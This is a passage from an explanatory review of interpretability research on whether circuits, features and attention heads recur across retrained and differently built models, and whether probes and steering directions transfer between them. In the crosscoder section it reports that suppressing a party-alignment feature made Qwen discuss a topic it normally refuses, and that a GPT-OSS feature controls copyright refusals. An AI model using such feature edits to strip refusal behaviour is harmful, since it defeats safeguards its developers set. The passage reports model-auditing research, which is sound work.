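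Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 does not allow an exact split, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks make an approximate one. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is a wave that depends on the first number plus a wave that depends on the second. The neuron is active only when the answer is in an approximate coset, their term for a set of numbers that lie close together on a particular circle. Neurons that use another circle respond to a different set, and after a few circles only the correct answer is in every set.

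The evidence covers many seeds, moduli and architectures. McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer neurons of trained networks with simple waves fitted to them, and most networks kept their accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies, meaning distinct ways of spacing the numbers around a circle, need only grow with the logarithm of the modulus. This held for clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

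McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to versions of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, that use different data structures. Whether the two count as one algorithm depends on what a researcher wants to know. The shared description is a better guide to what to look for in a new network. Researchers still need the distinction to predict which sums a network will handle poorly, because only the pizza has trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

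Even the shared description does not explain a large difference between architectures. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, which would be 29 for addition modulo 59. With a trainable embedding or another layer, it learns only a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, and point out that mathematicians have understood this task for centuries.

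### Networks that combine permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* extended the comparison to other mathematical groups. A group is, roughly, a set of actions that one can combine and undo. The main example is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab, which is the result of doing one after the other.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the networks compute the product ab using representations, which assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. The network looks up the two matrices and multiplies them. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when c = ab, because the matrices then cancel to give the identity matrix.

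The simplest useful representation of S5 is the sign, which is 1 for a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. If a and b are both odd, then (−1) × (−1) = 1, so ab is even. This rules out half of the 120 answers. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and identifies the answer uniquely. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

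In the network studied most closely, the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the output scores. Removing the product of the two standard matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference. The study then examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each, and found the same algorithm in all of them.

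The choice of representations varied, however. Across 50 seeds of one network trained on S5, runs most often learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned different ones or more than two. A representation's simplicity did not predict very well whether it would be learned. Another 4 × 4 representation appeared less often than the standard one, although it would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Transformers also learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. *A Toy Model of Universality* therefore argues for weak universality and against strong universality.

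Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disagreed about the algorithm itself. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team trained networks under the same conditions and found that they used cosets. In S5, for example, one coset contains the 24 reorderings that move the fifth object to position 3. If b moves the fifth object to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 1, then ab moves the fifth object to position 1. That leaves 24 possible answers, and a few more such facts leave only one, so on this reading the network can find the answer without multiplying matrices.

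The two readings are hard to tell apart. The 25 facts of the form "this object goes to that position" carry the same information as the entries of the standard matrices, because either set can be converted into the other using only scaling and addition. Finding the standard representation in a network's embeddings is therefore evidence for both readings, which differ only on what the neurons do with it. The same problem arose with the tiny XOR networks, where incompatible explanations passed the same tests.

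Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the accounts. They identified a structure they call a ρ-set circuit (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation) and tested their understanding with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network's internals to guarantee a minimum accuracy without checking every input. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a weak guarantee, so this test is more demanding than checking for a good fit.

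McCracken and colleagues have since conjectured that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. They tested this only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations, so the conjecture remains open for many other groups. In little more than two years, researchers gave four accounts of very small networks trained on tasks whose mathematics they fully understood. A claim that every seed learns the same algorithm depends on the account of that algorithm being correct.

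### Matching neurons between language models

Nobody has a complete description of a language model's algorithm, so researchers compare retrained models by looking for matching parts. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in another. They called a neuron universal if it consistently had a counterpart that was active on the same inputs, and only 1 to 5 percent of neurons qualified. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, and most belonged to a few recognisable families.

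The low share means that most neurons in one model have no counterpart in the next, so a simple catalogue of matching neurons is not possible. The models may still represent the same things. If superposition is common, two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, and no single neuron in one would correlate strongly with any neuron in the other. SAEs are meant to separate features that share neurons, but retraining an SAE on the same model also changes some of the features it finds.

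### How stable attention heads are

Attention heads are in one respect easier to compare than neurons, because their attention weights refer to tokens, which are the same in both models. Researchers can therefore compare the weights without first aligning the models' residual streams.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared about 1,200 small language models trained from different random seeds. They trained 24 kinds of model with two, four or eight layers from 50 seeds each, and two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small from five seeds each. The models had between 7 million and 124 million parameters. Bali and colleagues note that earlier studies of language models trained from several seeds had mostly compared task performance or the properties a probe could find.

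To measure a head's stability, the researchers ran 100 prompts through its model and a second model trained from a different random seed, recording each head's attention weights as a table for each prompt. They calculated the cosine similarity between the head's tables and those of each head in the same layer of the second model, averaged it over the prompts, and kept the highest score. They repeated this with all the other seeds and averaged the scores to get the head's stability. A stability of 1 means that every other model had a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

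Stability was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. In one type of eight-layer model, it fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 percent of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Letting heads match those in other layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches were still at the same depth, but matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

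The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each model, and found that those in early and late layers resembled one another more than those in the middle. If all the heads in a layer are similar, each will closely match some head in another model, whether or not it has a distinct counterpart there. Several heads may even be matched to the same one, because the matching is not one-to-one. A score of 1.0 in the first layer therefore doesn't show that every head has a distinct counterpart, and the dip in the middle may partly occur because more specialised heads are harder to match.

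Bali and colleagues also found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But the similarity between two completely different heads also falls with length. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that divides its attention equally among the current token and all earlier ones have a similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Some of the apparent instability on long prompts may therefore come from this drop in baseline similarity. The 100 prompts in the main experiment were 15 to 80 tokens long, so a score of 0.70 there suggests a real but incomplete resemblance.

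Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter by setting each head's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than others in the same layer. If this holds up, the heads that most need explaining in deep layers would be the ones least likely to recur in another model. But the evidence is thin, because they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each comes from only eight to 16 heads.

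### Training choices that make heads more repeatable

The study's clearest practical result concerns weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help set where a head attends, tended to be less stable. In the two versions of GPT-2 small, the correlations between query weight size and layer stability were −0.51 and −0.82. (They also report correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for the two-layer models, but any two points give a perfect correlation.) They therefore trained a matching set of models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that applies weight decay separately from its other updates.

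AdamW made heads clearly more stable in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks, but made little difference in the shallower models with MLP blocks. It barely changed how well the models predicted text, so two teams using different optimizers could train equally good models, one with much more repeatable heads than the other. Developers usually train large language models with some weight decay, so the AdamW results are probably the better guide to those models.

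The residual stream was more stable across runs than the attention heads that write to it, with either training method. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models represent the same pairs of prompts as similar, so rotating a model's stream does not affect the score. They suggest that heads which differ from run to run still add up to a similar result, which would help explain why the models behave alike. This is plausible, but the heads were compared by the cosine similarity of their attention tables, which is on a different scale from CKA, so the size of the gap between the stream and the heads does not mean much.

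### When and where heads form

Comparing finished models can miss similarities in how they develop. Trott looked for these in the Pythia models, whose developers released several sizes trained from nine random seeds each, along with copies saved during training. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tracked how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token.

In models of every size, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the training data. A single curve fitted to all the models using only the training step explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads eventually attended to the previous token more strongly.

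Trott also found an average correlation of 0.99 between the training curves of models of the same size, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These numbers overstate the agreement somewhat, because any two curves that rise early and then level off will be highly correlated. The saved copies also get further apart as training goes on. No copies were saved between steps 512 and 1,000, for example, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would seem to have formed together. The heads do form in the same early period, but the data are too coarse to measure how closely their timing agrees within it.

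Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others. Results across sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but overall agreement was low. The positional results also changed when Trott compared a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current token, though the timing results stayed the same. He did not test what the heads contribute to predictions, so the study shows that similar attention patterns recur, but not that the same mechanism does.

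It can be hard to tell what an attention head does from where it attends. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in the third layer attended from "lamb" to the word that settled its meaning, and this attention grew at about the same time as the model's ability to separate the meanings. But that word always came right before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also have attended to it.

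Rivière and Trott tested whether the heads were only tracking the previous token by inserting words between the clue and the ambiguous word, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and by using verbs as clues instead. The heads in the smallest model performed poorly after these changes, while several in the 410-million-parameter model were more robust. Removing the heads did make the models worse at separating meanings, particularly the smallest model. Rivière and Trott repeated the training analysis on all the seeds of that model, but a researcher who finds a "word-meaning head" in each of the nine seeds could still have found heads that mostly track the previous token.

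### What changing only the seed can show

If two networks share the same architecture, data and training settings, any real difference between them must come from chance. The random seed often sets both the initial weights and the order of the training texts, so researchers may not be able to tell which caused the difference. But they can tell that the architecture and data did not determine the result, as with the representations that appear in only some S5 networks.

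A part that appears with every seed is harder to interpret, because it may depend on a setting that never changed. Someone who trained 50 modular-addition transformers with normal attention might find the clock algorithm in every one with a neat circle, and conclude that networks add this way. With constant attention, the same task would have produced the pizza algorithm. Weight decay raises the same problem for language models. Bali and colleagues would have measured lower stability if they had used only Adam, so no single figure describes how stable attention heads are.

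The number of seeds also limits what an experiment can find. If one training run in ten produces an unusual solution, five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time, and 50 runs will miss it about 0.5 percent of the time. The S5 networks and the smaller language models of Bali and colleagues had 50 seeds, but their GPT-2 small models had only five, as did those of Gurnee and colleagues. Trott acknowledges that most developers do not release multiple seeds, and mentions Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions.

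It is therefore unclear whether the largest models vary more or less between training runs than these small ones. Bali and colleagues found that the least stable layers became less stable as models got deeper. Trott found that the training curves of larger models agreed more closely, even between different sizes. These results are compatible, since heads could form on a predictable schedule and still specialise in different ways, but they suggest opposite trends at larger scales.

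## Comparison studies: circuits and features across model families, sizes and architectures

Models from different developers usually differ in training data, size and architecture, whereas retraining experiments change only the seed. Comparing them is closer to the problem researchers face, because they want to know whether what they learned from last year's model holds in this year's. But the results are harder to explain, because any of these differences could cause a mismatch, and models could match because of something they happen to share, such as training data.

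### Circuits in different model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the circuit that transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters use to compare two numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models had very similar circuits at different sizes. In each, a few attention heads wrote the information needed for the answer into the residual stream. In other families, this information appeared much earlier, and many components contributed to it. Someone who had studied one Qwen model would know what to look for in another, but in a different family there might be no small group of heads to find.

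The study covers only one task, and the unit of analysis may explain part of the difference. A computation that involves many heads and MLP blocks could still be described with a few learned features.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also reports that circuits differ across architectures, in models with about a billion parameters. It warns that if the pattern holds at much larger sizes, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, Claude or GPT-4, though looser regularities might. One of the models, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Its circuits seemed to build on attention heads that attend to the previous token. One hypothesis is that all small mixture-of-experts models do the same.

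*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports the overlap between circuits, calculated as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For factual questions, the overlap was 0.74 between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models and 0.49 to 0.61 between model families. For modular arithmetic, it was 0.82 within Llama and 0.68 to 0.73 between families. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share two-thirds of their connections.

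These numbers are higher than the other studies would suggest, but they depend on how the researchers matched connections across models, which they did by correlating feature activations. The overlap between circuits for two unrelated tasks would be a useful comparison, since some connections may matter for almost any task. The high overlap for modular arithmetic is also surprising, given that small networks can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

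### One family at many sizes

Earlier results within a single model family had looked encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved during 300 billion tokens of training. They ranked every connection by its estimated effect and kept the smallest set that reproduced at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

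Their most detailed example is the indirect object identification task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to make later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

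The heads that did these jobs changed during training, but the steps stayed the same. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step. The figures were generally stable and above 50 percent, and the figure for the heads that produce the final answer was above 70 percent. The larger models used mostly the same steps, but they also used a type of head that detects duplicate tokens, which Pythia-160m did not.

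These measurements can miss differences, because a test designed around one algorithm can give another a fairly high score, as the clock formula did with a pizza network. The Pythia circuit also differs from the one in GPT-2 small, where researchers first worked it out. Both models contain copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small these heads work against the correct answer, while in Pythia they mainly suppress the wrong one and so help. A researcher who recognised the head in Pythia by its behaviour and assumed it had the same effect on the answer as in GPT-2 small would have been wrong.

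Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A short description of the steps could therefore cover every model size, but larger models tended to use more parts to carry them out.

The Pythia models all share a dataset and training setup, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their results were particular to this family. They also chose tasks simple enough for small models and thought that harder ones might allow more varied solutions. The Qwen results are consistent with this concern, since the similarity there did not extend beyond the family either. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls the evidence on whether circuits are universal mixed. Certain types of head appear in many language models, but this does not show that the models share the same circuits.

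### Matching features, and what chance would give

An SAE turns any model's activations into a list of features, which makes features seem easier to compare than circuits, but *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the lists from two models have no built-in correspondence. Researchers usually match features the way Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons. They pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlates most strongly with its own on the same text.

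The best of many correlations will be fairly high even if the models have nothing in common. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, handled this problem carefully when comparing Pythia-160m with Mamba-130M. Mamba reads text in order and updates a fixed-size state at each token. It is not a transformer and has no attention heads. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features at each layer, so every Pythia feature had almost 590,000 Mamba features to choose from.

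As a chance baseline, they matched Pythia's features to those of a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity. To estimate the highest score they could reasonably expect, they compared Pythia with a copy trained from another seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on a single Pythia model.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and a random SAE | Less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 0.196 |
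| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia models from two seeds | 0.725 |
| Two sets of SAEs trained on one Pythia model | 0.806 |

The similarity score between Pythia and Mamba was only 0.044 lower than the score between two Pythia models trained with different seeds. Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowered the score from 1 to 0.806, so much of the apparent mismatch between the two architectures comes from the SAEs. For over 60 percent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia. Matching features also tended to sit at the same relative depth. Mamba has twice as many layers, and a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to have its match around Mamba's layer 8. Neurons matched much less well, with an average best correlation of 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance.

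The features that matched best were mostly simple. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature, and features with such high correlations typically respond to individual tokens. These matches are real, but they are little evidence of deeper similarities, because both models use the same tokenizer and any language model has to represent the current token. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features for complexity, the more complex ones had lower correlations, even between two Pythia models.

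A low correlation is ambiguous because two features can respond to the same theme but prefer different examples of it. In one pair with a correlation of 0.355, one feature responded to kinds of intellectual works and the other to long words connected with books, videos and events. Below a correlation of about 0.2, most features had no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues could not confidently identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

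Once features are paired, researchers can also test whether they are arranged in the same way in both models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the directions of paired features using two measures that ignore rotation. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) looks for linear combinations of the two sets of directions that vary together, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was only 0.195, although random pairing scored almost zero.

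The gap between the two scores makes sense if the models' features are related by a map that stretches and shears, which can lower RSA scores but has little effect on SVCCA scores. The linear identifiability theorem allows such a map between models with identical outputs.

Both scores describe only a selected part of each model. Lan and colleagues dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation and other "non-concept" tokens, kept pairs that shared a keyword among their top tokens, and removed cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs, and only 7 percent in a comparison of two Llama 3 models. The random baseline used the same selected features, so filtering does not explain why the scores beat chance, but the 0.70 applies only to features that matched well enough to keep.

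The similarity score expected by chance also depends on how many features are compared. For 228 features about time in two Pythia models, the real pairing had an SVCCA score of 0.59, compared with 0.05 for random pairing. For 24 features about emotions, the scores were 0.83 and 0.15. Between two Gemma models, 21 features about countries scored 0.39, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

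### Crosscoders: one list of features for two models

Researchers can learn a single list of features for both models instead of matching two lists afterwards. A crosscoder takes the activations of two models on the same text, converts them into one set of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activations from that set. Each feature has a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction has length 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, A accounts for 90 percent of the total length, and researchers would call the feature mostly exclusive to A. A feature whose two directions have equal length is fully shared.

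A crosscoder can compare models with different numbers of dimensions, but it favours shared features, since a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, Qwen's directions still made up, on average, about 11 percent of the combined length of the two models' directions.

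They therefore built the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the list into a shared section and a section reserved for each model. A feature in Llama's section cannot help rebuild Qwen's activations. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the work, compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation. On artificial data with known answers, the new design found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive.

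In the section exclusive to Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Llama's section contained a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five crosscoders they trained on Llama and Qwen, and the American one in four, but some narrower features about Chinese politics appeared in only two or three. Most features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the tool for screening and following up with separate tests.

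The researchers set the sizes of the sections in advance, so the sizes don't measure how much two models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direction matching the party-alignment feature, and Llama could still represent the idea in some other way. Anthropic's post uses stronger wording, describing the feature as "absent" in the American models. Wang and colleagues had earlier raised a related concern that crosscoders may list one concept as two exclusive features if the models respond most strongly to different examples of it.

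### Shared circuits in vision models

Two models could have the same features and still use them differently, so finding shared features does not show that their circuits match. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the comparison to circuits, examining how much computation two large vision models share when both recognise a rabbit. Their method learns features across many layers of both models at once, with training that rewards sparsity and accurate outputs. They then pruned the features separately for each model and image class and checked which ones remained in both circuits.

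Typically, a few hundred features survived in both models of a pair. These features alone gave 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in each model. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model, which would be hard to explain if the features matched only because they happened to be correlated.

Adding everything outside the common part could raise accuracy only by the remaining 2 to 11 percent, but the rest may contribute more than that to the model's answers. If the common and uncommon parts can each recognise a rabbit, the common part will score well on its own however much the uncommon part contributes. To measure that contribution, researchers would also have to remove the common part and test the rest alone.

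For each pair of models, hundreds of other features existed in both but appeared in only one model's circuit. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret this as the models giving different weight to the same concepts. This difference matters as much as the agreement to a researcher trying to explain one model's answer, because a feature that helped one model recognise the rabbit might have contributed little in the other.

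This is the best evidence so far that circuits can carry over between separately trained models. But the percentages are relative to the extracted circuits, so they don't count anything in the original models that the circuits leave out. Vision may also be an unusual case, as *Zoom In* had suggested.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the broadest claim about convergence in 2024, when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. A photograph of a red ball on grass and a sentence describing it have the same cause, so models that learn either kind of data well enough should recover much of the same structure. They also argued that fewer representations work for many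 tasks than for one, that larger models are more likely to find the ones that do, and that training favours simple solutions.

To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the matching captions. For one measure, mutual nearest neighbours, they pick an image and list the ten other images the vision model places closest to it, then the ten captions the language model places closest to that image's caption. If three of the listed captions belong to listed images, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Other measures, such as CKA, compare the similarities between all pairs of items. Huh and colleagues found that the similarity between models rose with their capability.

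Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Measures like CKA give positive scores even to unrelated data, and these scores rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

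To correct the score, they shuffle the captions so that the captions no longer match the images, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set zero at the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed. If the real score is 0.60 and this threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA score and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to one another but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. A correlation of 0.45 still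 shows some association, and they claim to have found little evidence of global convergence, not to have disproved it.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accepted the correction but objected to the emphasis on neighbourhoods. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the result. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links the two models' networks share. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally rose with capability. Requiring link lengths to match weakened the trend for both the local and the global measure.

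The new measure is partly local, because the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (ignoring ties), and these links make up at least half of the network. But in both retests, relationships between items converge more than distances do. For interpretability, this is a fairly weak form of agreement between models. A rotation preserves distances, so if the distances differ, no rotation can line up the two models exactly, and a direction taken from one may need a more complicated translation before it can change behaviour in the other.

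### High similarity with different mechanisms

All these measures compare models' representations of the same inputs. They don't show which parts of a model produced a representation or which later parts use it, so a network that sorts a list and one that counts duplicates could still get a high similarity score.

Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "green tea cools" and later "green", both Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, tend to predict "tea". In a transformer, one head copies information about "green" to the position of "tea". When "green" appears again, an induction head finds that position and copies "tea" forward. Mamba also combines the two words and retrieves the result later, which Wang and colleagues call the same algorithm. But Mamba writes the combination into its state one position later, at "cools". When they replaced what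 entered the state at that position in layer 17, the score for the correct word fell sharply, while replacing it at other positions made no substantial difference. A researcher who looked for this information at "tea", where a transformer keeps it, would have missed it.

Different similarity measures can also give conflicting results for the same models. Lan and colleagues found layers where paired features had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of 0.03. The features responded to similar text, but their directions had little in common. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a circuit will carry over unless it comes with a causal test in both models.

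### What the models had in common from the start

Many of these comparisons involve models with the same training data. Pythia and the Mamba model were both trained on the Pile, a public dataset. This helps isolate the effect of architecture, but we can't tell from the high similarity whether models trained on different text would learn the same features. Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, and the pairs they discuss in detail each came from a single developer. The Qwen models presumably share much of their data and training methods too, so their circuits might be similar for reasons other than architecture.

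The same problem can make a result look like independent confirmation. Anthropic's post says that finding a party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model as well as in Qwen confirms that the method is consistent. But the DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further, so it could have inherited the feature. Comparisons between vision and language models are less prone to this problem, but some of the vision models that Gröger and colleagues tested, such as CLIP, were trained on captioned images.

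Shared data may matter less if the goal is only to apply findings to the next commercial language model, because developers train on a lot of the same public text. It matters more for the claim that features are universal, or for models trained on unusual data. Researchers could adapt Wang and colleagues' design to separate the two explanations. They could train one architecture on two collections of text with no overlap, keep the tokenizer fixed, and measure how well the two models' features match. They could then compare that score with the score for two models trained on the same collection from different seeds. The difference would estimate how much of the similarity comes from the data.

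## Transfer tests: using one model's directions, probes and audit results on another

Comparisons of features and circuits show how much two models resemble each other, but an auditor of a new model needs to know whether a tool built on an older model will work on it. Researchers test this by translating a steering direction or probe from model A into model B's coordinates and checking whether it still works.

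### Translating a direction

The translation is fitted on text that both models process. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 Wikipedia passages and recorded the residual stream a little under halfway through each model. For every ordered pair of models A and B, they fitted a map h_B ≈ M h_A + c from A's activations to B's, using a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. The passages have no labels for the concept of interest, so the fit can't favour that concept.

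A steering direction is a difference between two activation vectors, so the constant c cancels and a direction d in model A becomes Md in model B. A probe transfers differently because it turns a vector into a score. To use A's probe w on model B, researchers map B's activations back into A's coordinates with a reverse map N and take the dot product with w. Up to a constant, this gives the same score as applying Nᵀw directly to B's activations.

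The rules for transferring steering directions and probes agree if the map between the models is a pure rotation, but not if it stretches. Suppose B stores what A does with the first coordinate doubled, so that (x, y) becomes (2x, y). A push of (1, 1) in A then corresponds to (2, 1) in B, but a probe that computes x + y in A has to halve the first coordinate in B, so its direction becomes (0.5, 1). When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma by the steering rule, the probes kept at most 17 percent of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule, they kept 86 to 91 percent.

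The last step is to compare the carried tool with one made directly in B. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, express the result as recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_none) / (E_own − E_none),

where E is the size of the effect, such as accuracy on a test. If B answers 40 percent of questions correctly without help, 80 percent with its own direction and 70 percent with the carried one, R is 0.75.

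Researchers also have to test random directions of the same size, because almost any strong push changes a model's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues cite an experiment by Syed (2026), who mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

### Stitching models from one family

Stitching is a demanding test of a map between two models. The first layers of one model process the text, the map translates the residual stream, and the later layers of the other model finish the prediction. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) reports an early attempt with two sizes of GPT-2, in which only 3 of 11 runs classified film reviews clearly better than chance, at about 70 percent accuracy.

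Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did better in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by training two maps together, one in each direction, with a penalty if they failed to undo each other. The table shows the error in predicting the next token (lower is better).

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Starts in small, ends in large | Starts in large, ends in small |
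|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 hybrid that starts in the small model predicts text about as well as the small model alone, which is close to the best result one could expect. Chen and colleagues describe the results in general as close to the original models' performance, but this overstates how well the Gemma hybrid does. Its error of 3.28 means that it typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that the 2B model does.

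Individual tools transferred better than whole computations. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger one as a probe trained on that model. Chen and colleagues also transferred entire SAEs. A transferred SAE left up to 42 percent of the variance in the larger Gemma model's activations unexplained, so it could not replace a newly trained one. It was still a good starting point for training, and in the Pythia pair it reduced the computation needed for an accurate SAE by 30 to 50 percent.

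To test steering, Chen and colleagues took directions that make a model answer in another European language and transferred them between the two Gemma models. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own, but for others it hardly worked at all. It tended to work better for more common languages.

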